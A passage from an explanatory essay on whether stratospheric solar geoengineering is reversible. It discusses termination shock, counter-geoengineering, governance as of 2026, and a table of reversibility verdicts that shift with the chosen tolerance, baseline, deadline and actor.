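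A country that stopped its own particle-releasing flights would not get its old weather back. The Royal Society warns that a sudden reduction in particles in only one hemisphere would have further effects in some regions. In *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) discuss counter-geoengineering, in which an opponent would deliberately warm the planet or neutralise the particles. This would allow someone other than the deployer to reverse the cooling. They suggest that the prospect might deter a country from acting alone, but could also cause political instability.

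### What the programme would keep open

If the particles worked as intended, people would keep some choices that warming would otherwise remove. They could keep living with today's temperatures while they cut emissions, and some heat-sensitive reefs might survive long enough for later generations to decide what to do about them.

Other choices would take longer to carry out as the cooling grew. With 0.3 °C of cooling, people could return to a climate without particles almost at once. With 1 °C they would need about fifty years to do so gradually, and with 2 °C about a century. They could still choose to return, but might not live to see the result. Anyone who values a climate that nobody has ever deliberately adjusted would lose it on the first day of a real programme, as with Elliot's unmined dunes.

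Starting small would seem to protect the most options, but a programme small enough to end overnight may be too small to show how it affects rainfall in any region. Parker and Irvine suggest that scientists could study a low level of cooling, knowing that they could turn it off if something went wrong. However, the Royal Society thinks it might take decades to detect the effect on surface temperature with confidence, and detection is harder for a single region. Waiting instead might not provide the answer either, since some of the information would come only from trying the method.

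In 2026 governments are still mostly deciding what research to allow. Erbach (2026) briefed the European Parliament on the subject in May, in *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*. A month earlier the startup Stardust had published its own guidelines, in a field with few official ones (Hiar 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment. Refusing to deploy also closes options, at least if the method would work. If a reef that the cooling would have saved died during a ban, repealing the ban would not bring it back.

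### The verdicts

The table starts with the claim that, in the second decade after a sudden stop, the global mean temperature would be within 0.4 °C of what it would have been without the programme. Each later row changes one part of this claim. The figures come from Jones and colleagues' scenario, in which the programme masks about 1.2 °C of warming.

| What changes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| nothing | reversible in all eleven models |
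| tolerance of 0.16 °C | reversible in five of the eleven |
| regional rainfall instead of global temperature | unknown |
| ozone instead of global temperature | probably reversible, but poorly understood |
| species and people instead of global temperature | irreversible for any that have died |
| baseline is the climate at the start | irreversible by stopping alone |
| baseline allows for the programme's effect on emissions | depends on what governments do |
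| deadline of one year | irreversible, with about 85% of the cooling still in place |
| the phase-out adds at most 0.2 °C per decade | reversible in about sixty years, but not in twenty |
| the actor is one country that the others oppose | irreversible for that country |

A few of these results do not depend on anyone's priorities. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years. Once they have cooled the planet by a degree or more, nobody can return it to a climate without particles both quickly and gently, whichever baseline they choose. Stopping the injections also cannot restore the starting climate while the extra carbon dioxide remains in the air.

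But these facts don't settle whether the programme as a whole is reversible. A finance minister in a country that flies the aircraft might reasonably say yes after comparing the global average with the warmer world that the programme prevented, while a herder whose rains had moved, and whose government had no say in the flights, might just as reasonably say no. Better climate models could predict whether her rains would return, but not whether reversibility should be judged by the global average or by what happens in her district.
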